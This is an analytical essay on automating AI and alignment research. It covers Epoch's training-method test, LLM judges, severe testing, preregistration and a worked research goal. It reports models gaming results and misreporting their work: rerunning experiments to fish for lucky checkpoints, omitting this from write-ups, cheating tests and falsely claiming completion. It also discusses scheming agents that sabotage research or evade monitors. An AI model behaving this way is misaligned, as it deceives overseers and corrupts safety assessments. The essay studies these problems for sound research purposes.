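*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked models to invent a new training method. For comparison, Epoch used a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Benchmarks could measure how much the trained model improved, but not whether the method was new or whether it caused the improvement.

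Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Neither had seen the human paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results at similar running times and counted only the part of the gain that fell within the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

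Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods were based on. Few of the statements were false, so a reader could have checked each one and still been misled.

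People might also have scored low, since the human method came from a successful paper and most attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what Anthropic's models could do at the time.

Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This suggests that the models also struggled to carry out a good idea once they had one.

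Epoch has also tried to automate its own work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring guide (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these newer models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

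### How well do LLM judges agree with experts?

Expert grading is slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days. LLM judges are much faster, and several studies from 2026 have compared them with people.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts and several LLM judges score 50 research proposals. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare pairs of reports by research agents, with five experts per pair. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two people and two LLM judges chose between a model's proposal and a reference proposal. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) used old grant applications and their reviewers' scores.

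In the largest study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

| Study | Material | LLM judge and experts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IdeaScientist* | 50 proposals | Correlation 0.51–0.59 | Two experts: 0.56 |
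| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of reports | 68% agreement | Two experts: 58% |
| *Night Science* | Pairs of proposals | 77% on impact, 72% on originality | Guessing: 50% |
| *Grant Proposal Quality* | Grant applications | Correlation 0.22 | Two LLMs: 0.34 |
| Bao and colleagues | 5,000 pairs of hypotheses | 41–55% agreement | Two conference reviewers: 61% |

The correlations for the 50 proposals flatter the judges slightly, because they compare each judge with the average of two experts, which is less noisy than one expert's score. If ρ is the correlation between the experts and R is the judge's correlation with their average, the judge's typical correlation with a single expert is

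R √((1 + ρ) / 2),

assuming that both experts' scores vary equally. This gives 0.45 to 0.52, a little below the 0.56 between the experts, though with only 50 proposals the difference could easily be chance. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same effect. The models agreed with the reviewers' average better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but the best model did worse than the reviewers when the comparison was with individuals.

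The 68% agreement on research reports is close to the maximum, since even a perfect judge would match an individual expert only about 70% of the time. This estimate assumes that each expert independently picks the better report with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and setting this to 0.58 gives p = 0.7. However, the study had only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%.

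Bao and colleagues' judges did much worse, with no correlation above 0.35 on any quality they rated. This was partly because they rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. The experts were also unusual because each rated ideas about their own paper and tended to favour ideas like their own. The judges were models such as o4-mini, which are well behind today's. Training a small model on the scientists' ratings raised agreement to 62–69% in biology, so the ratings followed patterns a model could learn. A judge trained this way will also learn the scientists' biases, including their preference for ideas that are likely to be true over ideas that are new.

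Some of the disagreement comes from the experts. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

A judge that can recognise bad work may still be unable to recognise the best. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports a test in which three models reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished the small group chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters. Human reviewers gave these two groups median ratings of 6.5 and 5.3, though they had an advantage because the conference used their ratings to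 make its decisions. Even so, such a judge would give little guidance on how to improve to an agent whose work already matches an ordinary accepted paper.

Even a weak judge is useful for choosing among finished pieces. If quality and grades are normally distributed with correlation r, the top-graded piece out of K is on average r × κ standard deviations better than the average piece, where κ is again the expected highest of K standard normal draws. For 100 pieces κ is about 2.5, so a correlation of 0.35 gives a gain of 0.9 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.55 gives 1.4. The formula applies to 100 different pieces, not to one piece resubmitted 100 times.

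Using several LLM judges reduces random noise but not the errors they share. The models that graded the grant applications agreed with one another more than with the reviewers, which suggests that they shared some errors. Models may also favour work from their own model family. *IdeaScientist* measured this bias and found it negligible for one open Qwen model and larger for a Claude judge.

### Ability, goal or judge?

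Weak ability was not the main cause of the failures in the essay run. The repeat of that run used Opus 4.8, the same model that worked on the two unpublished questions. On those questions, it could also consult an AI reviewer repeatedly, but it never kept requesting reviews just to get a lucky verdict, and it dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The software and the time allowed also differed, but the most obvious difference is that the essay task was to top a leaderboard, while the task on the unpublished questions was to write a paper that experts would accept.

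Arcadia's agents also kept trying to maximise the score, as originally instructed, when the researchers asked for something else, which suggests that the goal was one cause of the behaviour. The judge made the problem worse because it could grade the same text differently on each reading. With consistent grades, resubmitting the text would have gained nothing, though the agents might then have looked for wording that the judge consistently overrated. To separate the two causes, someone could repeat the run with a neutral question and the same judge, and again with the original question and a grade averaged over many readings.

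For the two unpublished questions, weak ability is the better explanation. The goal was reasonable, except that it gave the agents no option to report failure, and the AI reviewer's main objections were right. The agents had the money and time to act on these objections but did not. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on an early idea.

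In Epoch's training task, the models had both weak ability and a bad incentive. They could not match the human method even when given the paper, and they reran experiments to benefit from noise. A clean score would have removed that incentive but would not have fixed the weak ability. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to raise their score on a research task without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

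## When does an agent's finding count as evidence?

Asking what the experiment would have shown if the claim were wrong is more useful than checking a report sentence by sentence. Philosophers of science have been asking this question for about a century. The write-ups from Epoch's models showed that sentence-by-sentence checking is not enough.

### Falsifiability

In *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper recalls describing to the psychologist Alfred Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that Adler's experience had now presumably become "thousand-and-one-fold".

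Popper suspected that Adler's earlier cases were no better as evidence than the new one. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. If any behaviour would fit the theory, even a thousand cases that fit do not support it.

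Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Finding no shift in 1919 would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. A confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people would expect to fail if they did not know the theory. The more a theory rules out, the better it is, which is also the idea behind Fajtlowicz's principle of the strongest conjecture.

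Popper warned that people can protect a theory by making its predictions too vague to fail, as astrologers do, or by reinterpreting it after a prediction fails. Research agents can protect a claim in a similar way by narrowing it whenever a reviewer objects. Narrowing it once may be honest, but after enough rounds almost no result could contradict the claim.

### Severity

A claim can be falsifiable without anyone having tested it properly. For example, the claim that a training method does not harm a model's mathematics is falsifiable, but a test of ten questions would almost never reveal a small loss. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, therefore sets a stricter requirement. Data support a claim only if two things are true:

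- The data agree with the claim.
- If the claim were false, the test would probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

Severity is the probability that a test would have given a result that fits the claim less well than the observed one, if the claim were false. Mayo gives the example of testing whether the average temperature of a body of water is above 150°F. A hundred measurements average 152°F, with a standard error of 1°F. The table shows how severely this result tests four claims.

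| Claim about the true average | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

If the true average were only 151, the measured average would have been below 152 about 84% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the water is warmer than 151. If the true average were 153, the measured average would have been below 152 only 16% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the water is warmer than 153. The same data can strongly support a small effect without supporting a large one. Mayo asks researchers to report at least one claim that their data do not support.

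The same reasoning applies when a test finds nothing wrong. In the August study, Chen and colleagues rejected a training method only if it lowered a general ability score by about 12 points or more. Suppose a method lowers a model's true accuracy on a 200-question test from 75% to 69%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is a little over 4 points, and the check will catch the loss only about 8% of the time. Passing is therefore almost no evidence against a 6-point loss, though it is good evidence against a 20-point loss, which the check would catch more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

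### Rewriting a vague finding

Suppose an agent reports that its training method "helps models admit what they don't know". This is unfalsifiable, because the agent has named neither the models nor the size of the effect. A testable version would be:

> After training with this method, the share of unanswerable questions that Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.2-3B each decline to answer will rise by at least 10 percentage points, measured on a new set of 1,000 questions and averaged over five training runs with new random seeds. The share of answerable questions that each model declines will rise by at most 5 points, measured on a set of 1,000.

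Both are small open models, and Chen and colleagues used Olmo-3-7B in their work on this failure. The limit on answerable questions stops a model from passing by declining everything. The 10-point minimum is a judgement about how large a gain is worth having. Without a minimum, a large enough test could confirm the claim with a gain of half a point.

The claim also needs a rule for deciding whether it has failed. Suppose each measured change has a standard error of 2 points. A measured rise of exactly 10 points on the unanswerable questions would give the claim a severity of only 0.5, like the claim that the water is above 152 degrees. For a severity of 0.95, the rise must be at least 10 + 1.645 × 2 = 13.3 points. A rise of 6.7 points or less on either model would refute the claim. A result in between leaves the claim undecided, and the agent should say so or collect more data. For the answerable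 questions, a rise of 1.7 points or less supports the claim and a rise of 8.3 or more refutes it.

This kind of refutation is statistical, whereas a single counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture for certain. A method that really adds 10 points would still fail on a given model 5% of the time.

### What a pass does to the odds

With the 13.3-point threshold, a method that really adds 15 points on a model would pass about 80% of the time, and one that adds exactly 10 would pass about 5% of the time. Bayes' theorem shows how much a pass should change someone's mind:

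odds after the test = odds before × (share of useful methods that pass / share of useless methods that pass)

Suppose one method in ten is useful, and a test passes 80% of useful methods and 5% of useless ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is useful by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 64%. If the test still passed 80% of useful methods but also passed 60% of useless ones, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.33 and raise the probability from 10% to 13%.

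Mayo objects to judging evidence by such ratios alone. The ratios, which statisticians call Bayes factors when they use them as tests, compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses but don't account for how many analyses the researcher tried. She compares a researcher who searches the data for a pattern and then presents it as a finding to a marksman who draws a circle around the closest cluster of bullet holes.

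The calculation can allow for this if its percentages cover everything the agent did. Suppose an agent may test a method up to ten times and reports only a pass. If the attempts are independent, a useless method will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A useful one will almost certainly pass at least once, so a reported pass multiplies the odds that the method is useful by about 2.5 instead of 16.

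Mayo's other objection is that the two hypotheses may leave out better explanations. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the ratio infinitely favours the rival hypothesis that 90% are white, though one swan is hardly evidence for that figure. Similarly, comparing a training method only with one that does nothing overlooks methods that make a model decline every question. The 5% has to cover every kind of useless method an agent might produce.

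How strongly several findings together support a claim depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the probability that a system is safe starts at 10%, and ten findings each triple the odds that it is safe. If the findings are independent, they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the probability rises to 99.98%. If all ten rest on the same evidence, they multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability rises to 25%.

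Most real collections of findings lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose ten findings share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, they would have come out the same whether or not the system was safe. Together they multiply the odds by

1 / (0.9 / 59,049 + 0.1) ≈ 10.

More findings that rely on the same assumption can never raise this above 10, so testing the assumption would be much more useful than adding an eleventh finding.

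### Fixing the claim before the result

A researcher can also make a test easier to pass by changing the claim after seeing the result. Preregistration guards against this by putting a time-stamped plan on record before the study. Mayo notes that US law requires researchers running clinical trials to specify in advance which outcomes they will measure, so that they cannot switch to a better-looking outcome if the trial finds no benefit.

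Chen and colleagues used a similar safeguard in the August study. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper without results that explained the motivation for its method, cited at least five earlier works, and set out the training objective, data and settings. The system froze this text under a permanent identifier and later published it unchanged alongside the score. The monitor that compared the paper with the code also rejected a method if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to apply again.

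This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale to fit the score, or from describing one method and running another. It also leaves a record of how many methods the agents tried, which readers need to judge how much of a winning score was due to luck.

Freezing a description does not prevent lucky results, since agents can freeze 150 honest descriptions and still benefit from having the best of 150 noisy scores. It also does not improve a weak benchmark. The study fixed the benchmarks and the scoring formula in advance, but it did not require the papers to include a prediction of how large the gain would be. The procedure therefore fixed what each agent would do, but not what result would show that its idea was wrong.

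The value of preregistration is disputed. Mark Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, argues that it can help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense but not in Popper's. For Popper, a test is severe if the predicted result would be improbable without the hypothesis, whatever the researcher's motives. Criticism from other scientists is supposed to deal with bias, but it is a weaker safeguard when agents produce findings faster than critics can read them.

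Rubin also argues that preregistration loses its advantage if researchers are allowed to depart from the plan for good reasons, because nobody knows how much this raises the error rate. The August study largely avoided this problem by tying approval to the exact code. Rubin notes that vague plans help less than precise ones, and cites a proposal that plans should ideally include code that analyses the data automatically.

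### Errors that nobody notices

All these safeguards assume that someone can recognise a good test. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this will often fail in alignment research. Their argument has six steps:

1. Automated alignment research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
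2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Someone must judge what results on proxies, such as honesty tests, imply about a system's real behaviour, and combine many findings into one probability.
3. The findings will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss. People's judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed, so agents trained on human feedback will tend to make the mistakes that people overlook.
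4. The errors will be correlated. Copies of the same model share weaknesses, reviewers share biases, and papers share methods and assumptions.
5. An assessment that misjudges these correlations can be badly overconfident, even if each finding is correct within its stated uncertainty.
6. Later research may not correct the mistake in time, because developers may already have released the system.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a safety assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the research. They set aside sabotage, which would be an additional danger.

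The fifth step is the most secure, because it follows from the arithmetic of shared assumptions. An assessment could reduce the problem by relying on a few decisive studies. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent chooses those studies, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

The third step is harder to establish. Human researchers also make errors that reviewers miss, so the case against automation depends on agents' errors being harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, reviewers will have to rush through a larger volume of research, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the target model that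 it is being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Models may therefore produce false results when they cannot produce real ones, but evaluators caught these cases, so the figures are not evidence that such errors escape notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and their prediction is about harder tasks.

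### Claims that are unsafe to verify

For some claims, even a perfect reviewer would have no test that is both safe and severe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it does to a person.

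Researchers who want to make AI more capable have many options between these extremes. To train a system to make money, for example, they could score it on trades with pretend money, then on trades with real money, and finally on the value of a company it runs. The risk increases at each stage, but they can usually try again after a failure.

The most direct test of whether a superintelligent system would seize power is to give it the opportunity. If it did seize power, researchers might not get to try again. They can safely test weaker systems, or put a strong one in artificial situations, but a dangerous system might pass those tests too, so the tests may not be severe in Mayo's sense.

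How serious this is depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. According to the note, people disagree about whether findings about today's models will apply to systems more capable than people, and about whether capabilities will grow gradually or in jumps. If growth is gradual, each system can serve as a fairly close test case for the next.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which answers much of the argument in the later paper by Bowkis and colleagues. He groups research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. Normal science, such as most biology and physics, requires more judgement, but experiments and further predictions help settle disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can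 only evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it.

By this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research, even though it introduced new concepts, because people could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is also normal science. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and companies have strong incentives to solve the evaluation problems these fields share, because they want to automate other sciences too.

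Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be harder to automate safely, but argues that automated empirical research could help. Agents could run large numbers of experiments on ways for people to check work with AI assistance. They could also study how a model's behaviour in areas people can check carries over to areas they can't, and examine the computations inside it. People could then decide whether to trust a piece of research partly from what they know about the system that produced it. Carlsmith's immediate goal is to have AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is more modest than aligning a superintelligence. Those systems could then help with the rest.

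Carlsmith concedes that a safety case for such a system is itself partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also concedes that experiments on checking conceptual work are difficult because the right answers are often unknown, and that if the research agents are scheming, they may sabotage the work or behave well only while people are studying them.

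His reply is convincing for many individual findings. The August study showed that held-out tests and audits can check whether a remedy for a known failure works beyond the benchmarks used to develop it. The experts who reviewed agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues recognised poor experiments, but the reviews were slow, so people may be able to judge this kind of work only in small amounts. The reviews also cannot show how many errors the experts missed.

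The reply is weaker for the overall safety assessment. Both sides agree that the assessment requires judgement, and even with good experiments on existing models, someone must still decide how far the results apply to a more capable one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

Researchers can test part of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents completed research projects whose results are too recent to be in their training data, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the known answers. They also suggest having non-experts use AI assistance to judge work that experts can check, and testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which requires combining correlated evidence. Carlsmith wants agents to help with experiments of this kind. Good results would make it more reasonable to trust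 agents with tasks that are hard to supervise, but such results can come only from tasks with known answers.

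## How should a research goal for an alignment agent be written?

Colton and colleagues advise setting a definite task where possible, which is a good starting point for a research goal. "Find upper bounds on the independence number" is already definite, but "Make the model honest about what it doesn't know" becomes definite only when somebody decides which models to train, which questions to ask them and how large an improvement is worth having.

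### Turning a concern into a task

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, calls this step formalisation and considers it the main bottleneck in alignment research. He lists five properties that determine how soon AI can take over a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on. Writing in March, he expected AI to roughly double the speed of formalisation within 18 months, but not to replace human judgement about whether a precise question captures the original concern. He had little quantitative evidence for this forecast.

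*Takes on Automating Alignment*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, urges researchers to turn alignment problems into tasks that agents can hill-climb. It also recommends keeping the validation data out of the agents' reach and planting honeypots, which are opportunities to cheat that expose any agent that takes them. The post does not report tests of these proposals.

A sensible measure can easily go wrong. The post suggests, for instance, judging a filter for training data by how much it reduces bad behaviour relative to the number of examples it removes. If agents simply divide the reduction by the number removed, removing one example for a reduction of 0.1 points scores higher than removing 1,000 examples for a reduction of 50 points.

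The UK's AI Security Institute also wants researchers to turn alignment's conceptual problems into measurable tasks. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a research-advice benchmark whose scores do not rise merely because models become more capable in general.

For now, people should decide which questions are worth asking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

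### An example goal

Admitting uncertainty was one of the ten problems in the August study. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a briefing with five parts: a definition of the failure, the scoring method, the names of the scored benchmarks with the model's current scores, a note that a hidden benchmark existed, and a list of rules. The briefing contained no questions from the scored benchmarks. The example below builds on that briefing.

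> Find a training method that makes small language models say so when they don't know an answer. Do not raise the score in ways that defeat this purpose.
>
> 1. **Decision.** If a method passes the final test, the developer will try it on its next 7-billion-parameter model. If none does, the developer will build a separate program to check the model's answers.
> 2. **Claim.** Before training, name at least two models and three question sets, and predict how the method will change the share of questions each model declines. A useful method raises this share by at least 10 percentage points on unanswerable questions and at most 5 points on answerable ones. Report the average of five training runs.
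> 3. **Baselines.** Compare the method with the untrained model, with the same model told "Say so if you don't know", and with a rule that declines whenever the model assigns its own answer a low probability. The method must beat all three.
> 4. **Store.** Test the method on the 20 stored cases, each a model and a question set on which an earlier method failed. If the new method fails on another model and question set, and fails again in a repeat, add that case.
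> 5. **Contribution.** A method counts as a new finding if it beats every stored method on at least one case, and does so again on new questions with newly trained models.
> 6. **Final test.** Nominate one method. The developer will test it once, on models and questions the agents have never had access to.
> 7. **Negative results.** A test that rules out a 10-point gain earns as much credit as a success.
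> 8. **Faulty metric.** If the scores reach their maximum, or rise without making the model more honest about what it doesn't know, stop and report this with examples. Such a report also earns full credit.
> 9. **Report.** Explain the finding on one page for a reader outside the project. List every attempt, and supply one command that reproduces all the numbers.

"Credit" means whatever the agents are working towards, such as a place on a leaderboard or permission to end the run. In the table, "tested" means that an experiment has shown that the clause, or something close to it, helps.

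| Clause | Failure it prevents | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A correct result that nobody needs | Excludes exploratory work | Inference |
| Claim | Vague claims, or claims fitted to the result | Five training runs instead of one | Used, but without a comparison |
| Baselines | Credit for a gain that one sentence could produce | Extra runs; may exclude promising early versions | Inference |
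| Store | Methods that suit only one model or dataset | Computing time that grows with the store | Inference from mathematics |
| Contribution | Near-copies of earlier findings | May discard a simpler version of a known method | Inference from mathematics |
| Final test | Scores inflated by luck or tuning | New data for every test | Tested |
| Negative results | Failures presented as successes | Agents may test hopeless ideas for easy credit | Inference |
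| Faulty metric | Long runs spent raising a meaningless score | People must check false alarms | Inference from two runs |
| Report | Findings that nobody can check | Time spent on writing and records | Partly tested |

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, used a check similar to the decision clause. A coding agent had to write down which decision each possible answer to its question would change, and in which direction, and discard the question if it could not. The agent also had to revise or discard questions whose answers followed from definitions. In the example, the answer would follow from definitions if agents trained a model to write "I'm not sure" and then measured honesty by counting how often the model wrote it. Nothing enforced these checks, and Fujimura did not compare runs with and without them.

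Fujimura's development runs also suggest that any sentence in a goal can steer an agent, even a sentence meant as background. The instructions limited storage and computing time, and in one run 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The next version told the agent not to base its topics on these limits and suggested studying societal problems instead of computer science. With that version, 14 of the 15 questions were about societal problems. Several instructions changed at once, so the effect of each is unknown.

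The baselines matter because simple instructions can work well. One of the human proposals that Chen and colleagues collected cites an experiment in which telling models to be honest improved their honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 points. If an instruction to admit uncertainty had a similar effect, a training method that gained 10 points might be no better than the instruction. Baselines also discourage needless complexity. In the August study, the agents' methods became more complex over the course of a run, but the more complex methods did not reliably score higher than others from the same stage.

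The clause on negative results is worded to deny credit to careless tests. The earlier limit of 6.7 points for refuting a 10-point gain assumed a standard error of 2 points. With a standard error of 8 points, refuting the same gain would require a measured loss of at least 3.2 points, which a method with no effect would produce only about 35% of the time. An agent could still earn easy credit by testing ideas that nobody expected to work. Requiring a reason for each method in advance, as Chen and colleagues did, would make this harder.

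The clause on faulty metrics is based on the backdoor experiment and its repeat, in which agents devised harder tests after reaching the maximum score. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of a saturated metric in advance by excluding any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored above 0.9. But when agents built tests for Li and colleagues, an LLM judge found that some files had leaked the answers. The resulting perfect scores looked the same as those on a test that was too easy, so the scores alone were not enough to detect the leak.

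### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

Clause 5 adapts the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a new bound only if it beats every stored bound on at least one graph. Graffiti can apply this rule safely because it compares exact values. Colton and colleagues point out that pure mathematics has no experimental error, so discovery programs like Graffiti need no statistics. Training experiments do have experimental error, so a rule that accepts a win on any dataset becomes more likely to accept a chance result as datasets are added.

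Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to win on each of 20 independent datasets. The chance that it appears to win on none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it appears to win on at least one 64% of the time.

A stricter threshold would solve this problem. If the chance of a false win on each dataset is 0.25% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one false win in 20 datasets is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%. But real improvements would fail more often. If a method's real advantage on one dataset is large enough to pass the 5% threshold 80% of the time, it would pass the stricter threshold only 37% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

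The example goal instead requires a repeat on new data. A useless method must then win by chance twice on the same dataset, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, again 0.25%. The method with a real advantage passes both tests with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The repeat also adds fairly little work, because only wins need repeating and a useless method wins on average on one dataset in 20.

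A single repeat isn't enough when agents try many methods. If agents test 150 useless methods on 20 datasets each, about 150 of the 3,000 comparisons will be false wins, and seven or eight of those will win again in a repeat. A second repeat would leave 0.4 on average. The developer therefore needs to know how many methods the agents tried, which is one reason the report should list every attempt.

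In practice, the datasets would not be fully independent, because a lucky training run can improve a model's answers on several of them. This makes the chance of a false win on at least one dataset lower than 64%, but it also means that repeating the experiment requires newly trained models as well as new questions.

Noise also affects the store, because a case enters it when an earlier method did badly, and sometimes that bad result was just chance. Suppose the earlier method's true gain was 6 points but its measured gain was only 2. An equally good new method will have a measured gain of 6 on average, so it will appear to be 4 points better. To avoid this, the agents should rerun both methods side by side, which roughly doubles the computing time. If each measured gain has an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between two gains has a standard error of 2.8, so the new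 method needs a lead of 4.7 points to pass the 5% threshold.

Checking for counterexamples also takes much more compute in alignment research. Pastorek could test each conjecture on 348,207 graphs, whereas one training run in the August study took about 30 minutes on a GPU. If the 20 stored cases combine four models with five question sets, five training runs per model take 10 GPU-hours for each method and 1,500 for 150 methods. Agents could save time by screening every method on one model and testing only the best few on all the stored cases, but they would miss methods that work only on the other models.

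No proof can settle the claim, either, whereas Chung's proof of Graffiti's conjecture covers every connected graph, including those the program never stored. A final test covers only a few models and questions, and one of the April methods worked well on small models but brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. So the developer in the example promises only to try a successful method on the larger model.

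Finally, a capable agent can learn how its judge behaves and exploit that behavior. Fajtlowicz could have explained every filter in Graffiti without changing the conjectures it produced, but the agents in the essay run took advantage of their judge's erratic grading. A research goal therefore has to explain enough for the agent to do honest work without revealing the whole test.

Monitoring helps only partly. Li and colleagues asked eight models to find the commands that gamed the score in records of 169 research runs. A typical record had 264 commands, and at least half of the records contained only one hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of hacks it found with the share of commands it flagged that were hacks. The researchers had used a model to insert most of these hacks, so natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

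### Keeping results readable

Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents for a final revision to make the papers more readable, and the expert reviewers still found them very hard to follow. The example goal therefore requires a short explanation from the start, though nobody has tested whether this works better.

Better evidence supports keeping complete records. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the usual paper with a package of the scientific argument, working code, a history of failed attempts, and the raw output behind each claim. On two benchmarks, the package raised accuracy on questions about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%, and the rate of successful reproductions from 57.4% to 64.4%. These figures are for the whole package, so they do not show how much the history of failures contributed. The format is meant for AI agents, and people may not find it any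 clearer.

A single command that reproduces the numbers also makes checking easier. In each of Fujimura's five evaluation runs, a reviewer from another model family used such a command to recompute the numbers in the first draft. The reviewer found problems of interpretation, which the agent then fixed.

Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification, a way to make a large body of research manageable. An agent would regularly produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection has shown. Its score would depend on how well a separate agent, given only those studies, could predict the original conclusions. People would then have much less to check. But the two agents might share concepts or shorthand that people don't understand, so a high score would not guarantee that people could follow the studies.

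Wen and colleagues found the methods from the April study fairly easy to understand, but they expect later methods to be harder to follow if training rewards only results. They propose training agents to produce work that people can understand.

### Do detailed goals hold agents back?

The example goal has nine clauses, but it leaves the choice of method and the order of work to the agents. Most of its detail defines what counts as a result. It therefore avoids the fixed workflows and lists of specific ideas that Wen and colleagues found made agents less effective.

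Li and colleagues found that detailed direction can help a great deal. They had agents build tests of whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's objection to a paper, with the aim of making the tests harder. They then gave the tests to a model whose scores the agents never saw. The model scored 80 on the test built with no human direction, 81 on the one built from a one-sentence description, and 39 on the one built from a detailed specification and source material the researchers had selected. All the versions they compared had passed an LLM judge's checks for correctness, feasibility and usefulness.

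In another experiment, an agent's test stopped getting harder after five rounds. Li and colleagues split the run in two and gave one branch three instructions about how to build the tasks, such as using complete software files instead of excerpts. The outside model scored 49 on that branch's test and 84 on the other branch's.

The detailed specification came with better source material, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the wording. Some of the helpful instructions were about methods, so telling agents how to work is not always harmful. A plausible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that detail helps when it gives agents information they lack and hurts when it fixes choices that they could make better after seeing early results.

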